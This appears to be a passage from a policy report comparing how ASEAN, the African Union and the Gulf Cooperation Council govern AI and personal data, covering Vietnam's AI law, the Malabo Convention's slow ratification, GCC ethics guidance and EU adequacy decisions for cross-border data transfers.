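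This is evidence that countries moving at different speeds can still converge, but payments had advantages that AI rules lack. Each new member makes the payment network more useful to the rest, and a country outside it can see what its shops are losing. A country that delays an AI law loses no customers, and may attract developers who prefer lighter rules. Central banks also had the staff and authority to do the work. Rafitrandi and Setiawan conclude that ASEAN can cooperate well enough, but has no equally strong institutions in other parts of the digital economy.

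The gap could also persist because the countries with the most to gain from DEFA are among the least able to implement it. Before the text was final, the OECD estimated that DEFA could raise trade within ASEAN by 13% if it resembled the CPTPP, 16% if it resembled the UK–Singapore agreement, and 20% if members made binding commitments on every subject. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were among those with the largest proportional gains, but the OECD expected them to have more difficulty implementing the agreement. The estimates assume that every member fully implements its commitments, and they leave out some of the knock-on effects of trade shifting between partners. The OECD treats them as likely upper bounds.

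Letting members move at two speeds may well be a step toward common rules for payments and electronic trade documents. The flexible rule does little for AI, because it helps members adopt commitments at different times and DEFA seems to contain no binding AI commitments.

### Vietnam legislates while its neighbours hesitate

Meanwhile, individual governments have taken their own approaches to AI. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law, Law No. 134/2025/QH15, in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law classifies AI systems as high-risk if they could do significant harm to life, health, legal rights or national security, medium-risk if they could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, and low-risk otherwise.

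Under Vietnam's AI law, a provider must classify its system before releasing it and notify the science and technology ministry if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems need records, human oversight and an assessment against the law's requirements, and the provider must arrange outside certification for those on an official list. Providers must also make clear when people are interacting with AI. The law also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in Vietnam. Systems already in use before March 2026 generally have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

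Vietnam's law uses risk levels, as the EU's does, but its duties for new high-risk systems formally took effect 21 months before the EU's postponed duties are due to start. Most existing systems are still in their transition period, so there has been little time to see whether the ministry can enforce the law.

Singapore has no general AI law and relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, but it passes binding rules for particular harms. In 2024, for example, its parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. The government argues that this approach lets it adjust as the technology changes. Unlike some of its neighbours, Singapore also has capable regulators for finance, health and data who can apply existing laws to AI.

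Four other large members have been somewhere in between, with plans that change often:

- Malaysia issued voluntary guidelines in 2024 and then began drafting an AI governance bill, which its government planned to bring to parliament around the middle of 2026.
- Thailand consulted in 2025 on principles for a law under which sector regulators, not the statute itself, would decide which uses are high-risk or forbidden.
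- Indonesia has had a non-binding ministerial circular on AI ethics since 2023. In 2025 it drafted two presidential regulations, one for a national roadmap and one on ethics, which need no vote in parliament.
- Members of the Philippine Congress have filed many competing bills, some of which would create a national AI authority.

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said the Philippines would propose a common ASEAN legal framework for AI when it chaired the bloc in 2026. The agreement that ministers signed in Manila that year left AI largely to cooperation.

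### Stopgap or sensible fit?

One view is that ASEAN's guidance is only a stopgap until countries pass their own laws, and that those laws will conflict without a common binding text. Rafitrandi and Setiawan point out that many digital initiatives in the region rely on soft law and voluntary compliance, without effective enforcement. They cite an estimate that incompatible digital rules already cost companies $15–20 billion a year. The estimate comes from a technology industry association with an interest in lighter regulation, and it covers digital rules in general, not AI. Still, the burden is plausible, and it falls hardest on small firms that cannot afford a lawyer in each country.

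The opposing view is that guidance suits a bloc with such unequal members, because a uniform law would either set duties that poorer members could not enforce or be too weak to add anything for richer ones. The EU's experience lends this some support, since most of its members named their AI Act authorities late despite having far more resources than Laos or Myanmar. Guidance also gives officials in countries with no AI policy a starting point, and they can amend it without reopening a treaty.

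The second view seems right about where ASEAN had to begin. But the guidance has done little to keep members' rules aligned once they legislate. Vietnam endorsed both guides along with the other members, then wrote its own categories and procedures into law, as it was entitled to do. A company selling a hiring tool in Singapore and Vietnam can now follow the ASEAN guide in both countries and still break Vietnamese law.

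The region's AI rules are not yet fully fragmented, because much of the work companies do under the ASEAN guide carries over to national requirements. A company that has followed the guide will have a risk assessment, a plan for human oversight and test records, all of which should help it prepare for Vietnam's requirements. But it has no assurance that the Vietnamese ministry will accept those documents. If Vietnam, and later Malaysia or Thailand, agreed to treat the ASEAN template as evidence of compliance, the region could have interoperable AI rules without a common statute. The cooperation planned under DEFA would be an obvious place to negotiate this, though no government would be obliged to agree.

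## How the African Union relies on treaties that each state must ratify

The AU's main binding instrument on digital matters is the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention. AU leaders adopted the treaty on 27 June 2014, but it took almost nine years to enter into force and still does not apply in most of the continent. The AU has an AI strategy but no AI treaty.

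### Nine years to reach fifteen ratifications

Under Article 36, the Malabo Convention enters into force thirty days after the AU Commission, the bloc's executive arm, receives the fifteenth ratification. Fifteen is only about 27% of the members, but ratification was slow. *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* (Diallo, 2024) lists the ratifications in order. Senegal's came first, in August 2016, and five years after adoption only five states had ratified. Mauritania provided the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, and the convention entered into force on 8 June.

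The African Union (2024) listed 21 signatures and 16 ratifications as of 8 July 2024, so the convention bound 16 of 55 members, or 29%. Signing was a poor guide to joining, since eight of the 16 parties had joined without signing and 13 signatories had not ratified. The other 26 members had neither signed nor joined. None of the AU's ten most populous countries was a party, although Nigeria, South Africa and Sudan had signed.

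The count was still 16 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025), but it may have risen a little since. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026), a campaign for ratification, gives 20 but does not name the new parties. Even 20 would be only 36% of the members. Kenya's cabinet approved the convention in 2025, but the National Assembly had not yet done so in September 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*.

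### What a party has to enact

A state that ratifies has to write the convention's minimum rules into its own law, so a bank in Accra still looks to Ghanaian law for its duties. The rules cover three subjects:

- **Online commerce.** Sellers must disclose certain information about themselves, and electronic contracts and signatures must have legal effect.
- **Personal data.** The state must set up a data protection authority and ensure that organisations handle data securely.
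- **Cybersecurity and cybercrime.** The state must make a range of acts criminal. Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention* also lists mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another.

A party that does none of this faces few consequences. The convention provides for a monitoring mechanism but leaves the AU to create it, and in 2026 Youth Democracy Cohort still listed the lack of one among the convention's weaknesses. Namibia ratified the convention in 2019 but still had only a data protection bill in 2025.

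The convention is also becoming outdated. For instance, it does not define a "personal data breach", and Diallo finds that it does not adequately address the legal questions AI raises.

### Why governments held back

Chatham House mainly blames the decision to put three subjects into one treaty. African countries had generally passed separate laws on data protection and cybersecurity, with different definitions of cybercrime and standards for evidence and interception. A government that accepted the chapter on personal data might still have had to rewrite its criminal law before joining.

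Governments also had other treaties to choose from. Thirteen African states have ratified the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened to countries worldwide in 2001. Seven of them joined between December 2023 and June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Malabo gained one party in the same period. When the UN's own cybercrime convention opened for signature in October 2025, 21 African states signed within a week. Algeria, which chaired the committee that drafted the UN convention, has not ratified Malabo. Several African governments said they wanted a UN treaty partly because Malabo was inadequate.

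Many governments have passed national laws instead. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a survey by a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 44 African countries with data protection laws as of April 2026. If Malabo has 16 parties, at least 28 of those countries legislated without being bound by it. Liberia had not signed Malabo as of the AU's 2024 list, but its president signed a data protection act and a cybercrime act in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Ratification would have added little at home for such governments. Its main extra benefit is cooperation with other parties, which is worth less while the largest countries stay out.

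Some AU treaties have taken effect faster than the Malabo Convention. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* shows that a charter on local government, adopted on the same day as Malabo, entered into force in January 2019. The agreement creating the African Continental Free Trade Area took 14 months to enter into force. The 2019 treaty for an African Medicines Agency had 31 ratifications by February 2026, according to ENA's *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty* (2026). But ISHR's *ACHPR89* (2026) reports that no state has ratified a 2024 protocol on the right to a nationality. Governments may have ratified the trade and medicines treaties quickly because these offered something no government could create alone, but a handful of treaties is too few to prove it.

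### The rules around the convention

Several other instruments deal with the same subjects, and they differ in legal force.

| Instrument | Year | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS data protection act | 2010 | Members of ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc |
| SADC model law on data protection | 2013 | No one; a template for southern African states |
| Malabo Convention | 2014 | States that ratify it |
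| AU Data Policy Framework | 2022 | No one |
| Digital trade protocol | 2024 | States that ratify it, once 22 have done so |

The AU Data Policy Framework covers all data, including the non-personal data that governments and companies hold. It encourages members to write national data policies, make their rules compatible and let data move across the continent, within limits that protect people and security. It also urges them to ratify the Malabo Convention. Companies cannot rely on the framework in court, though it can help governments plan.

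The digital trade protocol, part of the African Continental Free Trade Area, would go much further. AU leaders adopted it on 18 February 2024 and approved eight annexes a year later. Parties would generally have to allow data transfers for digital trade and could not normally require local storage, though they could restrict data for legitimate public purposes. The annexes add detail on subjects such as data transfers, payments, digital identity and emerging technologies. One sets out when a government may demand a program's source code, and campaigners want a similar exception in ASEAN's digital agreement.

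The AU's treaty table, which has entries as recent as June 2026, lists no date for the protocol's entry into force. By itself, this is weak evidence that the protocol is not in force, since the table seems to omit the Malabo Convention's date too. But the protocol needs 22 ratifications, and the Malabo Convention took nearly nine years to get the 15 it needed.

#### One state, several sets of duties

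Most African states belong to at least one smaller bloc as well as the AU. Côte d'Ivoire belongs to ECOWAS, ratified Malabo in 2023 and joined the Budapest Convention in 2024. The ECOWAS act allows transfers of personal data outside ECOWAS only to countries that protect it adequately, so an Ivorian company that wants to send customer records to Kenya has to consider whether Kenya does. Malabo does not require this check, because its similar test applies only to countries outside the AU. The two rules do not conflict, since the company can satisfy both by following the stricter one.

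The digital trade protocol could conflict with the ECOWAS act. If Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya both ratified the protocol, Côte d'Ivoire would have to allow the transfer unless it could justify a restriction, but the act might still forbid the transfer. Officials or courts would then have to decide which duty prevailed.

Overlap is also common among cybercrime treaties. Mozambique takes part in the Malabo, Budapest and UN conventions, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Mozambique Tightens Cyber Regulations With New Legal Measures*. Bloc memberships also change. Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, along with Mali and Burkina Faso, but it is still a party to the Malabo Convention.

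### The Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed a strategy for AI in Accra in July 2024. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas:

- using AI for development, in fields such as farming, health and education
- reducing its risks, including bias, disinformation and threats to security
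- building up electricity, computing power, data and skills
- cooperating within Africa and with other regions
- attracting public and private investment

These lead to fifteen areas for action. Only three are mainly about rules for AI systems, covering governance and regulation, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety. Most of the others are about helping Africans build and use AI, which makes sense for a continent that, by one estimate, receives 2.5% of global AI investment.

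The strategy encourages members to write national AI strategies, train specialists and develop rules for advanced systems, but it does not legally bind them to do so. It also sets tasks for the AU Commission, such as writing a five-year implementation plan and hosting an annual conference on AI safety and security.

CIPIT's *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy* describes two phases of implementation. The first, in 2025 and 2026, is for research, public engagement and finding partners and money. The second, from 2027 to 2030, is for reviewing progress and carrying out specific policies. The first phase was therefore meant as preparation, and it would be unfair to judge it by how many AI laws are in force.

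### What the first phase delivered

The first phase is almost over, and its clearest result is more policy documents. When CIPIT analysed the strategy, it named five countries with their own AI strategies: Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By April 2026 there were 16, according to the technology news site AlgeriaTech, which cites a report by the payments company Yellow Card. The number is clearly rising, though the two counts may use different definitions and some governments would have written a strategy without the AU's encouragement.

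A study by the Lawyers Hub, a digital policy organisation in Nairobi, and the French development agency AFD found that governments are writing strategies faster than they are building the bodies to implement them (summarised in iAfrica, 2026). Zimbabwe, for instance, launched its strategy in 2026, but none of the new bodies it proposed was operating when the study came out in May.

A few governments are trying to go beyond strategies:

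- Kenya's proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would create an AI commissioner and sort systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. The study warns that the bill's credibility depends on funding the commissioner from the first day.
- Nigeria has a wider digital economy bill that would put extra scrutiny on AI in finance, public administration and biometric surveillance. Fines would reach 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of a provider's annual gross revenue, whichever is greater. AlgeriaTech reports that parliament was expected to pass the bill by March 2026, but it was still pending after that date.

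South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy in the official gazette, then withdrew it in April 2026 after readers found academic and legal references that AI had generated. The Lawyers Hub study concludes that policymakers should check their own work as strictly as they expect AI companies to check theirs. The mistake was embarrassing but fixable, and it happened at the draft stage. The greater worry is that it suggests how thinly staffed such work can be, even in one of the continent's better-resourced administrations. Governments with fewer specialists are at least as likely to miss such errors.

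### Declarations or treaties

In April 2025, 52 of the 54 UN-recognised African states signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali. The signatories promised to safeguard privacy and transparency, share knowledge, cooperate on data flows and set up a $60 billion fund for AI. The declaration is a political commitment and needs no ratification. AlgeriaTech argues that this may make it more effective than a treaty at getting countries to develop AI policies.

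A declaration has some advantages over a treaty. More than three times as many states joined the declaration in one day as joined the Malabo Convention in ten years, and a government can act on it without waiting for parliament. Officials can also revise a declaration as AI changes, whereas Malabo has kept its 2014 wording. National data laws have spread among countries outside Malabo, which shows that governments don't need a treaty to legislate. They had other models, including the ECOWAS act, the southern African model law and the EU's GDPR.

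But the number of signatures mostly reflects how little states committed to by signing, since the declaration has no timetable or means of enforcement. Aissatou Sylla, an expert cited by AlgeriaTech, doubts that most signatories have the capacity to use the promised fund well, and notes that earlier African plans were announced but not carried out. Sylla still expects most African countries to have an AI policy within five years.

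The Malabo Convention is not much stronger than a declaration on enforcement, as Namibia's lack of a data law shows. In practice, the two differ in the duties that states owe one another. Kenya can write an AI strategy without Ghana's help. But Kenyan police seeking records from a Ghanaian phone company need a legal basis for the request and some assurance that Ghana will answer it, and a declaration cannot provide either.

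Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, in allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), thinks the lack of treaties is no longer the main obstacle to cybersecurity in Africa. The article's example is Operation Serengeti 2.0, which Interpol coordinated in mid-2025. Police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. The operation is good evidence that officials can achieve a lot through working relationships and shared intelligence, but not that they could do without law. Skweyiya-Gushu accepts that investigators still need lawful powers and admissible evidence.

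A declaration seems better than a treaty for getting governments to start on AI policy, and the AU would probably gain little from a general AI treaty now. A treaty is worth the wait for ratification where one state has to rely on another, as in data transfers and criminal evidence. Such treaties would do more good if each covered a single subject, so that a dispute over cybercrime did not delay data protection.

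### Staff and money

Neither tool works without people to apply the rules. CIPIT counts 37 working data protection authorities and seven countries with no general data protection law. The Lawyers Hub study counts 39 authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. This growth matters for AI because a data protection authority can already act against a system that misuses personal data. But a working authority may still be too small to investigate a bank or a foreign technology company.

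In May 2026, 24 delegations from the network of African data protection authorities adopted a plan for 2026–2030 that concentrates on enforcement, according to APA News' *Africa adopts five year roadmap for digital sovereignty* (2026). In September, the chair of the Senegalese parliament's law committee called for data protection authorities across the continent to have greater means to act, as allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports.

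Most of the large sums under discussion are for building AI rather than supervising it. The $60 billion fund in the Kigali declaration is for investment, and it is so far a commitment with no delivery date. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have launched a separate "AI 10 Billion Initiative", which is forecast to create up to 40 million jobs by 2035. For regulation, the Lawyers Hub study proposes a fund of $200 million over five years, or about $730,000 a year for each of the AU's 55 members if divided equally. That could pay for a small team of specialists in every country, which many now lack, but probably not for testing AI systems as well.

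## How the Gulf Cooperation Council coordinates through guidance

The GCC has no common law on AI or data protection. Its governments have instead agreed on an AI ethics manual and, by October 2026, a regional AI strategy, neither of which is binding. Lack of money is a much weaker explanation for the absence of binding rules here than in the African Union, because the Gulf states can afford regulators and already spend heavily on AI.

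### From ministerial committee to Supreme Council

Joint proposals usually begin in a committee of the ministers responsible for the subject, with help from the GCC's General Secretariat in Riyadh. For AI, this is the Ministerial Committee for Digital Government, which in June 2021 approved the Secretariat's plan for a team on AI and emerging technologies. Proposals that need the backing of the six rulers then go through the Ministerial Council, made up of foreign ministers, which prepares the Supreme Council's meetings. The committee can also issue guidance itself without sending it to the rulers, as it did with the AI ethics manual.

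The Supreme Council can approve a text, ask for more work or take note of it. It did all three at its summit in Manama on 3 December 2025, according to the final statement (GCC, 2025). The leaders approved unified rules for owners of jointly owned property. They praised Bahrain's programme for its year in the presidency but sent it to member states for study.

An approved text can be binding or "guiding". Members are supposed to put a binding unified law into force at home, as they did with the common customs law, but they may copy, adapt or ignore a guiding one. For example, the GCC extended a law on living aquatic resources "on a guiding basis" until the end of 2025, according to Oman Observer's *GCC initiates steps for a joint action on economic reforms*. Such a time limit may let governments try out a text before deciding whether to be bound by it.

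Even binding GCC measures can take a long time to carry out. The customs union began in 2003, yet leaders at the 2025 summit were still telling ministers to complete its remaining requirements. The common laws have also been hard to find. In June 2026 the Secretariat launched an online platform that brings them together, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *GCC Launches Platform for Unified Review of Gulf Legislation* (2026) reports.

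### The ethics manual and Bahrain's adoption of it

The Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use began as a Bahraini initiative and dates from 2023. iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025), an announcement by Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority, lists its core principles:

- preserving human autonomy
- making systems safe and reliable
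- promoting justice and avoiding discrimination
- protecting privacy and data security

The manual also calls for AI use that protects the environment and respects human dignity, Islamic principles and the national identity of the GCC states. Apart from the references to Islam and Gulf identity, most of this is similar to ASEAN's guide.

In July 2025, Bahrain adopted the manual and launched a national policy on the use of AI on the same day. The policy is mainly for officials who build or run digital services, but also for legislators, researchers and the public. Its instructions are to comply with Bahrain's data protection law, its law on state documents, its open data policy and the GCC manual. The authority also trains government staff to use AI, particularly in health, education and public services.

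If a Bahraini ministry wanted software to rank applications for housing support, the data protection law would already limit how it could use applicants' records, with possible penalties for violations. The manual adds that the software should not discriminate and that people should keep control of the decision. An official who disregarded those principles would be going against government policy, but a rejected applicant probably could not sue based on the manual alone. Adoption therefore made the regional text government policy in Bahrain, but not law.

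Bahrain proposed the manual, so it is also the member one would most expect to adopt it. Adoption by Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which already had their own ethics principles, would be better evidence that GCC guidance changes what governments do.

Some Bahraini legislators want a binding law as well as guidance. In April 2024 the Shura Council, the upper house of parliament, unanimously approved a proposal for a 38-article AI law. According to Al-Khalifa in *FALQs*, a blog series of the US Law Library of Congress, anyone who develops or sells AI systems would need a licence from a new AI unit. Nobody could rely on AI alone for decisions about human life, liberty or bodily integrity, and penalties would include up to three years in prison. Al-Khalifa calls this the region's first comprehensive AI law, but adds that the proposal went to the government for drafting and had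 yet to return to parliament. The iGA announcement fifteen months later lists several laws that officials must follow, none of them an AI law.

### A guiding strategy, but no unified law

At a forum of Gulf legislators in Abu Dhabi on 7 October 2025, the GCC's secretary general, Jasem Albudaiwi, listed the AI team's achievements as the ethics manual, a framework for AI in public services and another for using AI in climate prediction and disaster management (GCC, 2025). A "unified Gulf guiding strategy" for AI was in preparation. But Albudaiwi put "the absence of unified legislative standards" first among the remaining challenges, followed by data protection and the use of AI for harmful activities or cyberattacks.

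The Manama summit barely addressed the question eight weeks later. The Supreme Council had asked its Advisory Commission, a panel of citizens from the six states, to study several issues, including "unified policies and legislation for the use of artificial intelligence". The summit statement records that the leaders reviewed the commission's views. It does not mention a decision to adopt them or an instruction to draft a law.

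Digital government ministers met again in Bahrain on 29 October 2026, with Bahrain's chief of police, Tariq Al Hassan, as chair. Akhbar Al Khaleej's *Chairing the Tenth Meeting of the GCC Ministerial Committee for Digital Government* (2026) reports that Al Hassan said AI needed rules and ethics to govern its use, and welcomed the approval of the ethics manual and a guiding Gulf strategy. This is almost certainly the AI strategy that Albudaiwi had described a year earlier. It may have been approved before the meeting, since the Qatari account in Gulf Times' *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government* (2026) covers joint projects and digital services but mentions no decision on AI.

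Al Hassan also said that Iranian attacks on data centres and internet lines showed that digital infrastructure was part of the region's security. Such a shared threat could push the six governments towards binding cooperation on cybersecurity sooner than on AI ethics. As of early December 2026, no later summit appears to have taken up a unified AI law.

### Six data protection laws, and three more in financial zones

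The GCC has issued a framework for personal data privacy, which Oman Observer lists alongside the ethics manual. The framework has not replaced national law, and a company still has to follow the rules of each state where it operates. Some financial zones in the UAE and Qatar also have separate rules.

| Jurisdiction | Main law or regulation | Regulator | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 2016 | National Cyber Security Agency | Electronic data, outside the financial centre |
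| Bahrain | 2018 | Personal Data Protection Authority | General |
| Saudi Arabia | 2021, since amended | Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) | General |
| UAE | 2021 | UAE Data Office | Mostly private companies, outside zones with their own law |
| Oman | 2022 | Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology | General, with broad exceptions |
| Kuwait | 2024 | Communications and Information Technology Regulatory Authority | Providers that the authority licenses |
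| Dubai International Financial Centre | 2020 | Its own commissioner | Firms in the zone |
| Abu Dhabi Global Market | 2021 | Its own commissioner | Firms in the zone |
| Qatar Financial Centre | 2021 | Its own data protection office | Firms in the centre |

The laws are less settled than their dates suggest. The International Institute of Communications' *Data Protection Regimes in the GCC* reports that the UAE law gives companies six months to comply once the government issues detailed regulations, which it had not done at the time of the comparison. Oman had extended its own deadline to February 2026. Kuwait has the largest gap because its regulation does not cover organizations such as hospitals and shops.

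The national laws share many concepts because they draw heavily on the EU's GDPR, but they differ on when a company may use personal data without consent. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar allow a company to rely on its "legitimate interest" in some circumstances. Oman's law has no general list of alternatives to consent, although it exempts some situations entirely, such as carrying out a contract with the person concerned. A retailer that wants to train a sales-forecasting model on customer records might therefore be able to rely on legitimate interest in Bahrain but have to ask every customer for consent in Oman.

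The comparison's contributors work for Bahrain's telecoms regulator, the telecoms group Ooredoo, the law firm Pinsent Masons, a consultancy and the software company SAP. They want a regional framework similar to the GDPR and have an interest in getting one, since it would cut costs for companies like Ooredoo and SAP. But the differences they list are real and would add to the cost of any AI product that uses personal data across the region.

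Because the separate zones have their own rules, a bank with one office in the Dubai International Financial Centre and another elsewhere in the city may have to follow two data protection laws. The zone has also gone further on AI than the rest of the country. In September 2023 it introduced binding rules for processing personal data with autonomous systems, including generative AI. These were the first of their kind in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, according to *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025).

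### What the national AI strategies have in common

Albous and colleagues compared six national AI strategies, one for each GCC member, published between 2018 and 2024. They also reviewed related laws, policy statements, research and news coverage up to January 2025. Professional translators translated the Arabic documents into English, and two of the researchers coded the material for themes using a codebook written in advance. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

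Albous and colleagues find that the Gulf states practise "soft regulation", relying more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules. In 2024 the region's governments issued four new AI governance documents but added only one AI provision to their laws. Albous and colleagues accept that this approach helps governments adopt AI quickly, but warn of "ethicswashing", in which a government advertises high principles and does little to enforce them.

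All six strategies mention privacy and data protection. Accountability and transparency each appear in five, fairness in four, and human oversight and safety in three each. To find the unusual principles, the researchers took the natural logarithm of six divided by the number of strategies that mention each one. Privacy scores ln(6/6), or 0, and "benefit to humanity", which appears only in Qatar's strategy, scores ln(6/1), or about 1.79. The score measures how rare a principle is, not how important governments think it is.

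These counts suggest that the GCC manual adds to what members had already written. Human autonomy and safety are among its core principles, but each has a counterpart in only half of the strategies. If all six governments applied the manual, their policies would become more alike on the points where they now differ most.

The study counts a national strategy for Bahrain but says elsewhere that the country lacks a comprehensive one, so the six documents may not all be equally comparable. The researchers acknowledge that official texts can miss informal practice and cannot show long-term effects.

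### Why similar, wealthy states have not legislated together

ASEAN prefers guidance mainly because of the wide gap between its rich and poor members. That reason applies much less in the Gulf, where the six states are all fairly wealthy, share a language and have worked together since 1981. Competition for investment is a more likely explanation for the Gulf's use of guidance. The UAE wants to be one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, and Saudi Arabia wants to be a leading exporter of data and AI after 2030. Albous and colleagues report a Saudi commitment to invest $20 billion in AI by 2030 and a Qatari incentive package of $2.5 billion.

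Flexible national rules help a government compete. Under a 2018 law, for example, the UAE cabinet can give an interim licence to an AI project that no existing law covers and temporarily exempt it from federal legislation. A binding GCC law would probably limit such licences and exemptions, or at least require the other members to agree to them.

Each government has also built institutions it would be reluctant to weaken. Saudi Arabia created SDAIA in 2019 to set AI policy and standards, and the authority can audit organisations against its ethics principles. The UAE has had a minister for AI since 2017, and Abu Dhabi set up its own AI council in 2024. The federal government also has a Ministerial Council for AI and Development, which met in November 2026 under the deputy prime minister, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Ministerial Council for AI and Development Reviews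 Progress of Government Initiatives* (2026). A unified law would have to settle which powers these national bodies kept and whether a regional authority could overrule them.

Both explanations are inferred from what the governments have built, since they have not said publicly why they lack a shared law. They do say they want to cooperate. Al-Shorouk's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Sustainable Gulf Digital Links and AI Integration* (2026) reported a Saudi call for this in October 2026, but "integration" could just as well mean shared infrastructure as shared legislation.

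Competition could also be a reason to harmonise. Albous and colleagues recommend a regional AI hub so that governments stop duplicating one another's work, and the International Institute of Communications argues that consistent data rules would give investors more certainty. If investors are choosing between the Gulf and another region, all six states could gain from a single set of rules. But Saudi Arabia and the UAE can attract large projects on their own, so they would gain less from a common law and give up more freedom. The smaller members would probably benefit most from access to one regional market, which may partly explain why Bahrain proposed the ethics manual.

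## How personal data crosses borders within and between the blocs

Governments have regulated exports of personal data for much longer than they have regulated AI. The EU's 1995 directive restricted transfers to countries with weaker protection, so companies and regulators have about three decades of experience with transfers between regions with different rules.

The GDPR forbids EU member states from using data protection as a reason to restrict the movement of personal data within the bloc, so a hospital in Munich can generally send records to a laboratory in Lyon on the same terms as to one in Hamburg. The hospital needs a legal tool for the transfer if it sends the records to Singapore, or if somebody in Singapore remotely opens records stored on a German server.

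### Adequacy decisions

The most convenient tool is an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out the procedure, in which the Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the text, and the Commission adopts it. Companies then need no further safeguards. The work falls on governments, because the Commission has to examine the other country's data law, its regulator, its courts, and its police and intelligence agencies' access to private data.

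Sixteen countries and territories have an adequacy decision from the European Commission, including Japan, Argentina, the United Kingdom and, since January 2026, Brazil. The decisions for Canada and the United States cover only certain commercial organisations. No member of ASEAN, the AU or the GCC has an adequacy decision.

Kenya is the closest to joining the countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate. The EU diplomat Ondrej Šimek announced Africa's first adequacy dialogue in his 2024 *Opening remarks* to African regulators in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that the technical talks ended in November 2026, after two years. Kenya would also recognise the EU, and *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) presents the arrangement as the first of its kind between the EU and an African country. But both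 sides still have to adopt their decisions, so for now a German company sending personal data to Nairobi needs another legal mechanism.

Brazil's case suggests how long the remaining steps could take. The EU launched its formal procedure in September 2025, and both sides adopted decisions in late January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). At that pace, Kenya could have a decision in the first half of 2027.

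Singapore has enforced a data law for much longer than Kenya, but it has no EU adequacy decision. Legiscope's *Singapore–EU Data Transfers* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company, found in July that nobody had announced talks on one. It also warns companies not to mistake the EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement for an adequacy decision.

An adequacy decision can also end suddenly. The Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements with the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020, because US law did not protect Europeans' data well enough from government surveillance. Companies that had relied on them immediately needed another legal basis. *Schrems II Implications for Data Transfers from the GCC*, by the Gulf law firm Al Tamimi, discusses how the second ruling matters for the region. No Gulf state had an adequacy decision, but the ruling also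 applied to transfers made under contracts, requiring companies to check what the destination's government could do with the data.

#### Has the EU ever treated a bloc as one unit?

In theory, the EU could recognise a bloc such as ASEAN as providing adequate data protection. The European Commission (2025) notes that it can recognise an international organisation as well as a country, and in July 2025 it did so for the European Patent Organisation. But that decision covers data sent to the organisation itself, such as patent applicants' details, not data sent to companies in its member states. A similar decision for ASEAN would cover transfers to its secretariat in Jakarta but not to a bank in the same city. To cover banks across the region, the Commission would presumably have to find all eleven member countries adequate, including those with no working regulator.

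The EU is more willing to deal with a bloc as a whole when less depends on each member's law. It wrote a joint guide to contract clauses with ASEAN, but has left open whether to deal with the Gulf states together or individually. EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes the adoption of the EU mandate by the Council* describes plans for a separate partnership agreement with each of the six GCC states, while the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2025) provides for trade talks with the bloc, with individual members, or both. None of these plans gives Gulf companies free access to European personal data.

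### Contracts, corporate rules, certificates and consent

Without an adequacy decision, most companies use model contractual clauses, which bind the recipient abroad to protect the data. In the EU's version, the sender and recipient choose the set of clauses that fits their roles and describe the data, the purpose and the security measures. They then assess whether the destination's laws would prevent the recipient from complying with the clauses. If not, they sign, and no regulator has to approve the contract. The clauses are free, but a company pays for the legal work and may have to repeat it for every destination. Their main weakness is that a contract between two companies cannot bind the recipient's government.

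Binding corporate rules do a similar job within a corporate group. The group writes one set of data protection rules that all its companies must follow, and a national authority in the EU approves them after the Board gives an opinion. This often takes more than a year, so it mainly suits multinationals. *Actualité du CEPD*, a news item from the French regulator CNIL, announces the Board's final text on such rules for groups that process data on behalf of clients. The rules do not cover outside suppliers, and European approval does not automatically count elsewhere. Thailand, for instance, set up its own procedure for certifying corporate rules in February 2026.

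A company can also have an outside assessor certify its privacy practices. The largest international scheme for this is the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, which grew out of an APEC system. The company pays an approved assessor to check its practices against a common set of requirements. The Global CBPR Forum (2025) launched the certificates in June 2025 with about 100 companies, covering more than 2,000 entities.

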